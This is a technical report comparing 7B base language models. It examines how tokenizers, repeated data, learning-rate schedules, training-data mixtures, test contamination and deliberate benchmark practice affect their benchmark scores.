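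The same number of tokens can also cover different amounts of text, because the models use different tokenizers. Comma's vocabulary is twice the size of Meta's, so its tokens are probably somewhat longer. If they were 10 percent longer on average, a trillion of them would cover 10 percent more text. According to the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, 10 percent more data at this scale lowers the loss by about 0.003, or 15 percent of the effect of doubling the data.

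Walsh and colleagues tested the overall effect of a new tokenizer by training two 1B models on 100 billion tokens of the same dataset. OLMo 2's larger vocabulary raised the average on the OLMES tests from 59.8 to 60.6 and MMLU from 34.8 to 35.2, both in the completion format. Such small gains could be partly chance, but they suggest that the tokenizer is a minor cause of gaps on these tests, as long as it preserves the text, unlike OpenLLaMA v1's.

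The language of the training tokens also matters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes Qwen3 8B's 36 trillion tokens as multilingual, and Apertus's first 15 trillion cover more than 1,000 languages. Nearly all the tests in 7B comparisons are in English, so some of these tokens probably add little to the scores.

### Repeated text

A model learns less from a text with each repeated pass. By the second pass it already predicts many of the tokens well, so its errors are smaller and change the parameters less. In later passes it also increasingly learns the exact wording, which helps little with new text. The 6ND estimate still counts every pass in full.

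Comma was trained on far less distinct text than its token budget suggests. In the main stage of the one-trillion-token run, Kandpal and colleagues used their best sources six times, but only a quarter of their large collection of patents. Their list of sources adds up to roughly 1.26 terabytes of distinct text, or about 315 billion tokens at the four bytes per token they assume, so the model processed each text about three times on average. RedPajama was large enough to train OpenLLaMA v1 without repeating a whole source.

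For the two-trillion-token model, the developers ran through the same mixture twice. Some sources had six passes in the main mixture and two in the cool-down mixture, so doubling made 16 in total. Kandpal and colleagues expect diminishing returns from so much repetition and say that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would probably do better. A trillion new tokens of similar quality would therefore probably add more than the 2.7 points gained here. Repetition can still be sensible, since the alternative may be to add poor text.

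### Why an unfinished model is a poor substitute

The Allen Institute publishes many checkpoints from its OLMo training runs, but comparing LLaMA 7B with one saved after one trillion tokens would be unfair to OLMo, because the learning rate had not yet been fully lowered at that point. The learning rate sets how large each change to the parameters is. Developers usually raise it quickly to a peak and then lower it gradually. Large changes early on speed up learning, and small ones at the end let the parameters settle, which lowers the loss further.

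LLaMA 7B and OLMo 2 7B both used a cosine schedule with a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a planned final value of a tenth of that. After the initial rise, the rate at a given point is

rate / peak = 0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt / T))

where t is the number of tokens so far and T the length of the schedule. LLaMA's schedule ended at one trillion tokens, so its final rate was 10 percent of the peak. Walsh and colleagues set OLMo 2 7B's schedule for five trillion tokens, so after one trillion its rate was still 91 percent of the peak. They stopped the main stage at about four trillion, with the rate at about a fifth of the peak. They then trained three copies on 50 billion selected tokens each, lowered the rate to zero, and averaged the results.

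These final stages can raise scores a lot. Olmo Hybrid 7B went through two final runs of 100 billion tokens each, and the developers merged the results. Its math score rose from 27.0 to 61.2 and its programming score from 17.1 to 32.9, while its score on multiple-choice science tests rose only from 67.4 to 70.9. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports similar gains for two other models, whose average scores excluding programming rose from 26.2 to 40.5 and from 27.9 to 46.3. The selected data and the falling learning rate both contribute, but these results don't show how much each adds. A final stage with many math problems may also work more as practice for the tests than as general learning.

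Checkpoints are more useful for following a single model, because its architecture and most of its data stay the same. For example, training the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B beyond roughly the first 400 billion tokens apparently improved its use of answer letters on MMLU more than its knowledge.

The Olmo Hybrid run gives a rough estimate of the effect at larger token counts. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B's MMLU score after about 3.1 trillion tokens. By the end of pretraining, after about twice as many tokens, it led Olmo 3 by 3 to 4 points on broad sets of multiple-choice tests. If its lead on MMLU was similar, doubling the tokens from 3 to 6 trillion raised its MMLU score by 3 or 4 points, though part of that gain must come from the falling learning rate.

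### Models of this size in 2025 and 2026

Llama 2 7B still has many users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists 31 million downloads, ninth among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Qwen3 8B is fourth with 63 million. In Kandpal and colleagues' results, Qwen3 8B leads LLaMA 7B by 75 points on HumanEval, 42 on MMLU and 40 on MBPP, but by only 1 point on PIQA and HellaSwag. MPT-7B even scores slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on HellaSwag, with a thirty-sixth of the training tokens. PIQA and HellaSwag can no longer show most of the progress since 2023. The scoring format probably hides some of it too, since Qwen3 8B's ARC-Challenge score of 57.2 is typical of the completion format, and current models score much higher on that test when they answer with letters.

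Olmo Hybrid 7B, whose training data is public, gets good results for its compute. In its developers' comparison, no open-weight dense model trained with the same compute or less has a higher average score. Olmo Hybrid scores 43.1 on MMLU-Pro after its final training stages, which use selected data, compared with 36.6 for Olmo 3 7B. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 8B, trained on more than three times as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid, leads fully open models of its class on knowledge tests, but their claim is for the instruction-tuned version.

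In a comparison by its developers, Ministral 3 8B outscores Google's larger Gemma 3 12B on most tests. The exception is TriviaQA, where Ministral scores 68.1 and Gemma scores 78.8. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Qwen3.5 9B the most intelligent model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. That rating is for the version that reasons before answering, so it can't be compared with the base-model scores above.

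Newer designs also need fewer tokens for the same result. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares two base models from Alibaba, both outside the 7B class. The newer model has about a third as many active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the compute. It still scored higher on 8 of 14 benchmarks.

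## How much of a gap comes from the data mixture?

When two models have the same size and token budget, the training text is the most likely cause of a large gap on a single test. In experiments that change only the text, HellaSwag scores vary by as much as 18 points. Averages over many tests vary much less, because a mixture that helps on one kind of test often hurts on another. Among released 7B models, OpenLLaMA v1 and v2 come closest to a controlled comparison. Their developers replaced nearly all of the data for v2, and the average score rose by about 1 point.

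### The LLaMA and RedPajama mixtures

Web pages make up 82 percent of LLaMA's training text. Most come directly from Common Crawl, and the rest come from C4, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. For a training run of 1.4 trillion tokens, Touvron and colleagues list each source's share and the number of passes over it. Dividing a source's tokens by its passes gives the amount of distinct text. Wikipedia, for example, supplies 4.5 percent of the tokens, or 63 billion, in 2.45 passes, so it contains about 26 billion distinct tokens. The table compares these amounts with Weber and colleagues' counts for RedPajama.

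| Source | LLaMA, share of training | LLaMA, distinct tokens (billions) | RedPajama, tokens (billions) | RedPajama, share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 853 | 878 | 72.6% |
| C4 | 15% | 198 | 175 | 14.5% |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 98 | 59 | 4.9% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 26 | 24 | 2.0% |
| Books | 4.5% | 28 | 26 | 2.1% |
| arXiv | 2.5% | 33 | 28 | 2.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 27 | 20 | 1.7% |

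RedPajama and LLaMA's training data contain similar amounts of text from most sources, but RedPajama has much less code. RedPajama's figure for books probably still includes Books3, since it is about the same as LLaMA's figure, which includes Books3.

The sampling weights of the data sources differ more than the amounts of text in them. LLaMA 7B processed 45 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 45 billion from books. A trillion-token run that sampled RedPajama in proportion to its contents would process about 20 billion from each. If Geng and Liu trained OpenLLaMA v1 that way, it processed less than half as much text from Wikipedia and books as LLaMA 7B did.

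RedPajama's Common Crawl snapshots are also newer, dating from 2019 to 2023, while Meta's date from 2017 to 2020. Both teams used classifiers to keep web pages that resemble the ones Wikipedia cites. For code, the RedPajama team removed files with very long lines or few letters and digits. Meta applied similar rules but did not publish its thresholds.

The scores of RedPajama-INCITE 7B give some idea of how much these differences matter. On 16 tests from HELM, INCITE averages 43.1 and LLaMA 7B averages 47.2. Most of the gap comes from four tests that rank given answers by log-probability, where INCITE trails by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 2.2 on the other twelve. Weber and colleagues suspect that both the data and the low learning rate they had to use on their older chips contributed to the gap.

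OpenLLaMA v1 helps separate the two causes, because Geng and Liu used the same data with LLaMA's learning rate. On six tests that both teams ran in EleutherAI's harness, v1 averages about 1 point higher than INCITE. On the eight tests in Geng and Liu's comparison where scores are clearly above chance, it averages 1.1 points lower than LLaMA 7B. The differences between RedPajama and Meta's data therefore seem to lower scores on tests like these by only about a point.

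### OpenLLaMA v1 and v2

For OpenLLaMA v2, Geng and Liu switched to RefinedWeb's web pages and StarCoder's code, and kept only 8 percent of RedPajama. The team, chips, model size, training settings and budget of one trillion tokens stayed the same. The tokenizer changed because v2's has to preserve the runs of spaces in code.

Geng and Liu do not list each source's share of v2's mixture, but the mixture may resemble the one used for Amber, a 7B model with LLaMA's architecture whose data differs from v2's mainly by including C4. *LLM360* (2023) reports that Amber's data contains 292 billion tokens from StarCoder, more than six times the 45 billion tokens of GitHub code that LLaMA 7B processed. If v2's mixture is similar, it also has far more code than LLaMA's.

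The table gives v2's scores from openlm-research, with the change from v1 in brackets. The second score is length-normalized on every test except ReCoRD.

| Test | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 56 (+3) | 75 (+3) |
| PIQA | 79 (+3) | 80 (+3) |
| ARC-Challenge | 39 (+2) | 41 (+3) |
| ARC-Easy | 73 (+1) | 70 (+2) |
| BoolQ | 72 (+1) | – |
| OpenBookQA | 30 (0) | 41 (+1) |
| ReCoRD | 89 (0) | 89 (−1) |
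| WinoGrande | 66 (−1) | – |

The average of all 21 scores in the developers' table rises from 55.0 to 55.9. The average of the first scores on these eight tests rises from 61.9 to 63.0, which is also LLaMA 7B's average. The gain on HellaSwag is very unlikely to be chance, because it is roughly 5 standard errors and about ten times the typical gap between two runs that differ only in their seed. The gain on PIQA is less certain, at about 2 standard errors.

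MMLU is missing from the developers' table, but the first Open LLM Leaderboard tested v2 on it. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automatic notice posted to model pages, lists 41.3 for v2. The same kind of notice from Hugging Face lists 35.7 for LLaMA 7B. For v1, the leaderboard scores of the smaller and larger versions give only a wide range:

| Model | Training data | MMLU, 5 examples | HellaSwag, 10 examples |
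|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B v1 | RedPajama | 26.9 | 62.7 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B v1 | RedPajama | 43.7 | 75.2 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | v2 mixture | 41.3 | 72.2 |
| openllama-7b-base | v2 mixture | 42.8 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | Meta's mixture | 35.7 | 77.8 |

Hugging Face gives scores for the 3B and 13B models. The 7B v1 model presumably scored between 26.9 and 43.7 on MMLU, so the new data could have added many points or almost none.

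The fourth model is an outside attempt to repeat v2. According to Hugging Face's *openllama-7b-base*, its developer trained on the same sources for nearly a trillion tokens, using 128 Nvidia H100 chips. It scores 4.2 points higher than v2 on HellaSwag, a bigger gap than between v1 and v2. But the leaderboard's 72.2 for v2 is probably too low. Geng and Liu measured 75 for v2 without solved examples, whereas LLaMA's score is higher on the leaderboard than in their run. The faulty automatic conversion of OpenLLaMA's tokenizer could explain v2's lower leaderboard score.

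Both models trained on the v2 mixture beat LLaMA 7B on MMLU, by 6 and 7 points, but trail it on HellaSwag. Part of the MMLU lead may come from better use of the answer letters, which the leaderboard used for that benchmark.

The leaderboard averages in these notices are harder to compare. LLaMA 7B averages 46.4 and v2 averages 38.7, but only v2's average includes DROP, a reading test on which it scored 5.5. On the six tests they share, v2 averages 44.3.

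### Strengths and weaknesses of MPT and Falcon

MPT-7B and Falcon 7B score within about 2 points of LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag, yet all three differ widely on other tests. These results come from the Llama 2 paper by Touvron and colleagues:

| Test | Solved examples | MPT-7B | Falcon 7B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| PIQA | 0 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
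| TriviaQA | 0 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 63.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0 | 11.6 | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| MBPP | 3 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 |

MPT-7B is the best of the three at programming but well behind LLaMA on TriviaQA. Falcon 7B is ahead of MPT on NaturalQuestions and far behind it on code. Averaging the scores would hide these differences, and the ranking would depend on how many programming tests were included.

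Falcon's training data could plausibly explain why it is weak at programming. Weber and colleagues describe RefinedWeb as containing only web pages, without the separate code collection in LLaMA's mixture. Falcon's zero on HumanEval probably reflects a fault in the test, so MBPP gives the better estimate, and Falcon scores half as much as MPT on it. A large share of code in MPT's data would fit its scores. LLaMA's extra passes over Wikipedia would fit its lead on TriviaQA, since Meta used the part of that test whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles.

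Comma v0.1-1T is a clearer case because its full mixture is public. Only 9 percent of the mixture is Common Crawl text, while 27 percent is research papers, 13 percent is code and 13 percent is Stack Exchange. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, the model scores 14 points lower than LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag and 17 points higher on HumanEval.

In *The Fine Line*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) followed four 7B models, including OpenLLaMA and Amber, through their training checkpoints. The models' programming scores were similar at first and then moved apart. Amber's score fell for a while between 200 and 300 billion tokens, and Yang and colleagues think the data was probably the cause.

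### Experiments that change only the data

The released models differ in more than their data, so controlled experiments are better evidence of the data's effect. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, keeping the models otherwise nearly identical. All the models used the same architecture and tokenizer, and all were tested without being given solved examples.

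| Dataset | Main contents | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Government documents | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Openly licensed text | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed text, many languages | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 22 varied sources | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
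| Comma | Openly licensed text | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| OSCAR | Lightly filtered web pages | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | Carefully filtered web pages | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

The choice of dataset changes HellaSwag by 18 points but MMLU by only 3. Models this small and briefly trained have learned too little for large differences to appear on MMLU, so the small change doesn't show that MMLU depends little on data. Comma and FineWeb tie on ARC, and Comma's lead of 0.4 points on MMLU is no larger than one standard error. These results give little support to the occasional claim that Comma's text is better than FineWeb for academic knowledge. FineWeb's leads of 8 points on both HellaSwag and PIQA are much more convincing.

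Kandpal and colleagues' openly licensed collection probably leads to weak HellaSwag scores because it has little text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. They cite other researchers' finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on such text. The 7B Comma model is also weak on HellaSwag, so this is one effect of data that persisted from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and from 28 billion to a trillion tokens.

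Comma's developers also used small models to set its mixture. They trained one on each source that was large enough, and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored better. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. Patents were the second-largest source, but the developers left most of them out of the main mixture. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better than the developers' judgement.

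Kandpal and colleagues also tested the mixture at full size with their two variants of Comma v0.1-1T, which share the same batch size and learning-rate settings. One used the standard mixture throughout. In the other, patents made up two-thirds of the first third of training, the standard mixture followed, and the last third favoured high-quality sources related to the benchmarks. Patents thus made up nearly a quarter of all its tokens, compared with 4 percent for the first model. The two averages are almost the same, but scores on single tests differ more:

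| Test | Standard mixture | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| HellaSwag | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| MBPP | 37.2 | 34.6 |

The better text at the end of training may have made up for the patents at the start. We therefore can't infer much about the final model from each source's share of the whole run without knowing the order in which it was trained on them. The 2.1-point drop on HellaSwag is probably real because the test has little noise, but the gain of nearly 5 points on BoolQ could easily come from a change in how often the model answers "yes" rather than "no".

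### Do small experiments predict 7B results?

Developers can rarely afford to train a 7B model on every dataset they consider, so they usually rank datasets with smaller models, as DCLM 7B's developers did. This works only if the ranking stays the same for larger models.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 datasets, including RefinedWeb, C4 and several versions of Dolma. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset, with 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that looked better at a small size also gave the better 1B model, averaged over the three seeds.

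Models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80 percent of pairs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the small models would get about 60 wrong. But each small model needs only about 2 percent of the larger one's compute, because training compute here grows with the square of the model size. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

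Small models rank data mixtures more reliably on some tests than on others. Very small models gave useful rankings on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed much more compute, and BoolQ was almost useless until the full-size runs. Scoring models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, often helped.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) is more pessimistic about these results, stressing that some datasets look better at 150 million parameters and worse at 1 billion. Both readings are compatible with an accuracy of 80 percent. Developers can probably rely on small models to avoid a clearly bad dataset, but the results are more doubtful when choosing between two good ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that even at 1B, the scores of some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds.

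The loss of a small model seems to be a good guide to how the choice of training data affects the loss of a larger one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares models with 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same datasets. Their losses were highly correlated across datasets, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The strength of the correlation depended on the test text and on the size of the small model. But a dataset that gives a lower loss may not give a higher score on a particular benchmark.

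None of these experiments reaches the scale of the 7B comparisons. LLaMA 7B took nearly 70 times as much compute to train as the largest models in *DataDecide*. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but this comes from a single check with fine-tuning data, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

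### What two released models can show about their data

A released model can show that its data is good enough to reach a certain score. Comma v0.1-1T scores higher than LLaMA 7B on MMLU and programming benchmarks, so a developer can match LLaMA on those tests without unlicensed text. This is true even if some of Comma's lead comes from its training settings.

It is hard to show that one dataset is better than another because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, released models differ in their data, training method and design all at once. INCITE and OpenLLaMA v1 were trained on the same data, yet their averages differ by about a point, as much as those of OpenLLaMA v1 and v2, whose data differ. A one-point gap in average score is therefore weak evidence about data, even when the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

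A large gap on one kind of test is better evidence of a data effect, especially if a controlled experiment found the same effect, as with Comma and HellaSwag. Even then, the comparison may not show what caused the gap. OpenLLaMA v2's gain on HellaSwag could come from RefinedWeb's pages, the new code data or the new tokenizer. Telling these apart would take at least one more training run, for example with RefinedWeb's pages but v1's code data and tokenizer.

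## Had the models seen the tests, or practised for them?

If a model's training text includes a test's own questions, the model may have memorised the answers. Researchers call this contamination and treat it as a fault. Training on other questions of the same kind gives the model practice, which can also raise its score, and many developers now add such material on purpose. Among the 2023 models, contamination probably accounts for a few points on a few tests. Practice matters more when one of the two models being compared is recent, and on school mathematics it can explain most of the gap between their scores.

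### The two tests that OpenLLaMA's developers dropped

Geng and Liu also ran OpenLLaMA on two tests, CB and WSC, that they left out of their results table. In CB, the model decides whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In WSC, it works out which noun a pronoun refers to. They dropped both tests because OpenLLaMA did suspiciously well, and hypothesised that the training set might be contaminated. They did not publish the two scores or report searching RedPajama for the questions, so the hypothesis remains untested. Chance could also have played a part, since the public versions of CB and WSC have only 56 and 104 questions with answers. For a model that gets half of the CB questions right, the standard error is almost 7 points.

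Leaving out the two tests was fair to LLaMA, because OpenLLaMA's very high scores on them would have raised its average. But a developer who judges contamination by the score alone will notice only large effects. If leaked questions had lifted OpenLLaMA's BoolQ score from 68 to 71, the score would have looked ordinary. Nobody has shown that the tests Geng and Liu kept are free of contamination.

CB and WSC belong to SuperGLUE, which also includes BoolQ, ReCoRD, RTE and WiC, so the scores on those four tests give some indirect evidence. If RedPajama contained all of SuperGLUE, OpenLLaMA 7B v1 should have done unusually well on them too. It trails LLaMA 7B on BoolQ and ReCoRD, and leads by one point on WiC, where both models score about as well as guessing would. Its 4-point lead on RTE is only about one standard error, because that test has fewer than 300 questions.

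A leak is not the most likely explanation for the ARC-Easy scores, although they look more suspicious because even OpenLLaMA 3B beats LLaMA 7B, 69 to 68, under the raw scoring rule. Larger models tend to memorize more, so leaked questions should have helped OpenLLaMA 13B at least as much, but it only ties with LLaMA 13B at 75. OpenLLaMA 7B v2 also scores a point higher than v1, even though its developers replaced nearly all of the training text.

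### How Meta searched Llama 2's training data

Meta did what Geng and Liu did not, and searched the whole training set of Llama 2 for text from the tests. The Llama 2 paper describes a procedure with five steps:

1. Write out each test question exactly as the model receives it, and convert it to tokens.
2. Find every run of more than 10 tokens that appears in both the question and the training data. The two versions may differ in up to four places, but not in the first 10 tokens or at the end.
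3. Count the tokens of the question that lie in such runs. Their share of all its tokens is the question's contamination percentage.
4. Form four overlapping subsets of questions: clean (under 20 percent), not clean (20 percent or more), not dirty (under 80 percent) and dirty (80 percent or more).
5. Compare the model's average on each subset with its average on the whole test. The test counts as affected only if all four differ by more than two standard errors.

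If a 60-token question shares a run of 45 tokens with a web page, it is 75 percent contaminated, which counts as neither clean nor dirty. Earlier checks were cruder and usually counted a question as contaminated if a single run of 13 words or tokens also appeared in the training data, regardless of what share of the question it made up.

Short matches can mislead, because phrases from a question may appear separately on many unrelated pages even if the whole question appears on none of them. Meta therefore repeated the analysis, setting the minimum match length at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. It reported the longest minimum at which each test still looked affected, which was 40 tokens for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU.

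For the 7B model, only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met the criterion:

| Subset | HellaSwag, questions | HellaSwag, score | MMLU humanities, questions | MMLU humanities, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7,391 | 70.5 | 3,996 | 40.8 |
| Not clean | 2,651 | 81.3 | 709 | 54.9 |
| Not dirty | 9,194 | 72.4 | 4,185 | 41.1 |
| Dirty | 848 | 83.7 | 520 | 56.9 |
| All questions | 10,042 | 73.3 | 4,705 | 42.9 |

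The clean HellaSwag questions illustrate the calculation. A random subset of 7,391 questions would have an average close to 73.3, with a standard error of

√(0.733 × 0.267 / 7,391) = 0.0051, or 0.51 points

The clean average is 2.8 points, or about 5.4 standard errors, below the 73.3 for the whole test. That 73.3 is about 4 points below the HellaSwag score in Meta's main results, so the contamination check must have used a somewhat different evaluation protocol.

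### How much did the copied questions add?

Llama 2 7B scores 13 points higher on the dirty HellaSwag questions than on the clean ones, and 16 points higher on the dirty humanities questions. The effect on the published scores is much smaller, because most of the questions are clean. If the model would otherwise have done no better on the other questions than on the clean ones, contamination raised its HellaSwag score from 70.5 to 73.3 and its humanities score from 40.8 to 42.9. The humanities make up a third of MMLU, so the effect on the full test is about 0.7 points, a small part of Llama 2 7B's 10-point gain over LLaMA 7B.

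Even these estimates may be too high, since the copied questions may simply be easier. A question that quotes a famous text will match many web pages, and a model trained on those pages will probably do well on the subject. Many of MMLU's history questions quote long passages from historical documents. When a match requires a run of at least 50 tokens, these questions are far more likely to match than one-line questions, but matching the quotation doesn't reveal the answer. BoolQ has the same problem, because its passages come from the web but its questions and answers do not. Separating the effect of memorization from that of easier questions would require testing the same questions on a model that wasn't trained on the matching pages.

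The 70B model provides a weak check for memorization, since it should have memorized more than the 7B model. Its overall score exceeds its clean score by 3.1 points on the humanities, which is more than for the 7B model, but by 2.5 points on HellaSwag, which is slightly less. The smaller gap on HellaSwag doesn't rule out memorization, because scores that are already high have less room to rise.

Contamination skews a comparison when one model trained on more of the test than the other. If both trained on the same test material, both scores rise and the gap between them changes little. Many of HellaSwag's correct endings come from WikiHow articles, and the web data used to train LLaMA 7B, MPT-7B and Falcon 7B probably included a good number of those articles. Llama 2 7B leads LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag by only 1.1 points, and a modest difference in how many of the articles each trained on could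 account for that.

Meta's search can also miss contamination. Requiring all four subsets to differ protects against false alarms, but it misses moderate effects on small tests. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so two standard errors are more than 4 points, and leaked questions could raise the score by about that much without the test counting as affected. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, which share few long runs of tokens with the original.

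More recent checks are designed to find these as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from GSM8K. The comparison covers exact matches, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check is manageable for a small set of training tasks, but much harder for trillions of tokens of web text.

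### Giving every model the same practice

A model can improve greatly on a test without having seen any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for all the ways developers let knowledge of the tests shape the training. Some developers add questions and answers to the pretraining text, and others choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The paper argues that this makes scores a poor basis for comparing models, though it does not consider it cheating.

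They ran 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, through EleutherAI's harness. They divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports begin to mention such practices. To compare the two groups at equal training compute, they fitted this formula to the scores:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, α is the slope after that point, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

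To correct for this, they gave every model the same practice before the test. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems, or 200 million tokens. Every model went through the material three times. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant on either test, so essentially all of the measurable lead had disappeared. They also measured how much the best score available at each level of compute had risen since November 2023, and about a sixth of that rise remained.

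Two further experiments support the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones, and the gap disappeared when both the copies and the originals were given further practice. The researchers also tested ARC and HellaSwag in two formats. The newer models had a large lead when answering with letters but no significant lead in the completion format. Memorized questions should have helped in both formats, so practice at answering with letters is a likelier explanation than contamination.

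Practice also reduces the amount of pretraining a model needs to do better than guessing on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, the older models needed about 10²² operations, a quarter of LLaMA 7B's training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a fifteenth as much.

Recent 7B models can still be better than old ones. The formula compares models with equal compute, but many recent models have had several times as much as LLaMA 7B, and the part of their lead that comes from the extra compute remains. The older models may also have caught up in real skill after fine-tuning, since working through 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics. Equal scores after fine-tuning therefore don't prove that the earlier lead came only from practising for the tests.

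### Does the remedy give reliable rankings?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 tests, fine-tuning every model separately on each test's own training questions. The tests then ranked the models in more similar orders. The average Kendall correlation between two tests' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with an increase for 274 of the 276 pairs. NaturalQuestions' average correlation with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

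Fine-tuning itself could have created the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before fine-tuning, by how well they predicted documents from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the rankings after fine-tuning. They conclude that the method measures a model's potential, meaning what it can do once adapted to a task.

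The evidence is less direct for comparing two models of the same size. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so part of the agreement reflects differences in size. LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA are not among them. Zhang and colleagues also left out six tests on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the agreement look stronger. They acknowledge that the method is costly, that many tests no longer come with training questions, and that some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

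A more serious criticism is that the result depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one 1.5B model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on 500 problems from MATH varied by more than 16 points, depending on the dataset. They also point out that the practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU itself tests knowledge.

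Their alternative hardly needs a training set. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then practises on the test questions without the answers, and the training rewards it for giving its own most common answer. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a test's questions and found almost the same scores on the other half. Several specially tuned mathematics models had led their common 7B base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared with the new method. One exception was a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It kept a consistent lead, so some special tuning seems to add ability that simple practice does not.

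Equal practice might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a benchmark as a game between developers. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so at least one developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. If every model is tuned before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in that equilibrium the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

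### Practice in the OLMo recipes

OLMo's public training data shows in detail what such practice looks like. Walsh and colleagues finished training OLMo 2 7B on a mixture of 50 billion tokens. About half was selected web text, 21 percent was mathematics, and 17 percent was FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. To guard against contamination, they removed any FLAN document that shared 10 percent or more of its short word sequences with a test item.

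The mathematics, by contrast, was aimed openly at GSM8K. It included the training questions that come with the test, copies of them with different numbers, and about 6.5 billion tokens of artificial problems and solutions in a similar style. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's scores before and after the final stage:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.1 | 67.5 | +43.4 |
| DROP | 40.7 | 60.8 | +20.1 |
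| NaturalQuestions | 29.0 | 36.9 | +7.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.6 | 79.8 | +7.2 |
| AGIEval | 44.6 | 50.4 | +5.8 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 63.7 | +3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.4 | 31.0 | +3.6 |
| TriviaQA | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.3 | 83.8 | +2.5 |

The learning rate also falls to zero during this stage, but that doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K. When Walsh and colleagues ran the stage on ordinary pretraining text, the score on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5 to 27.0, while MMLU rose by 2 points. A run of 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised the score on the GSM8K sample to 63.5.

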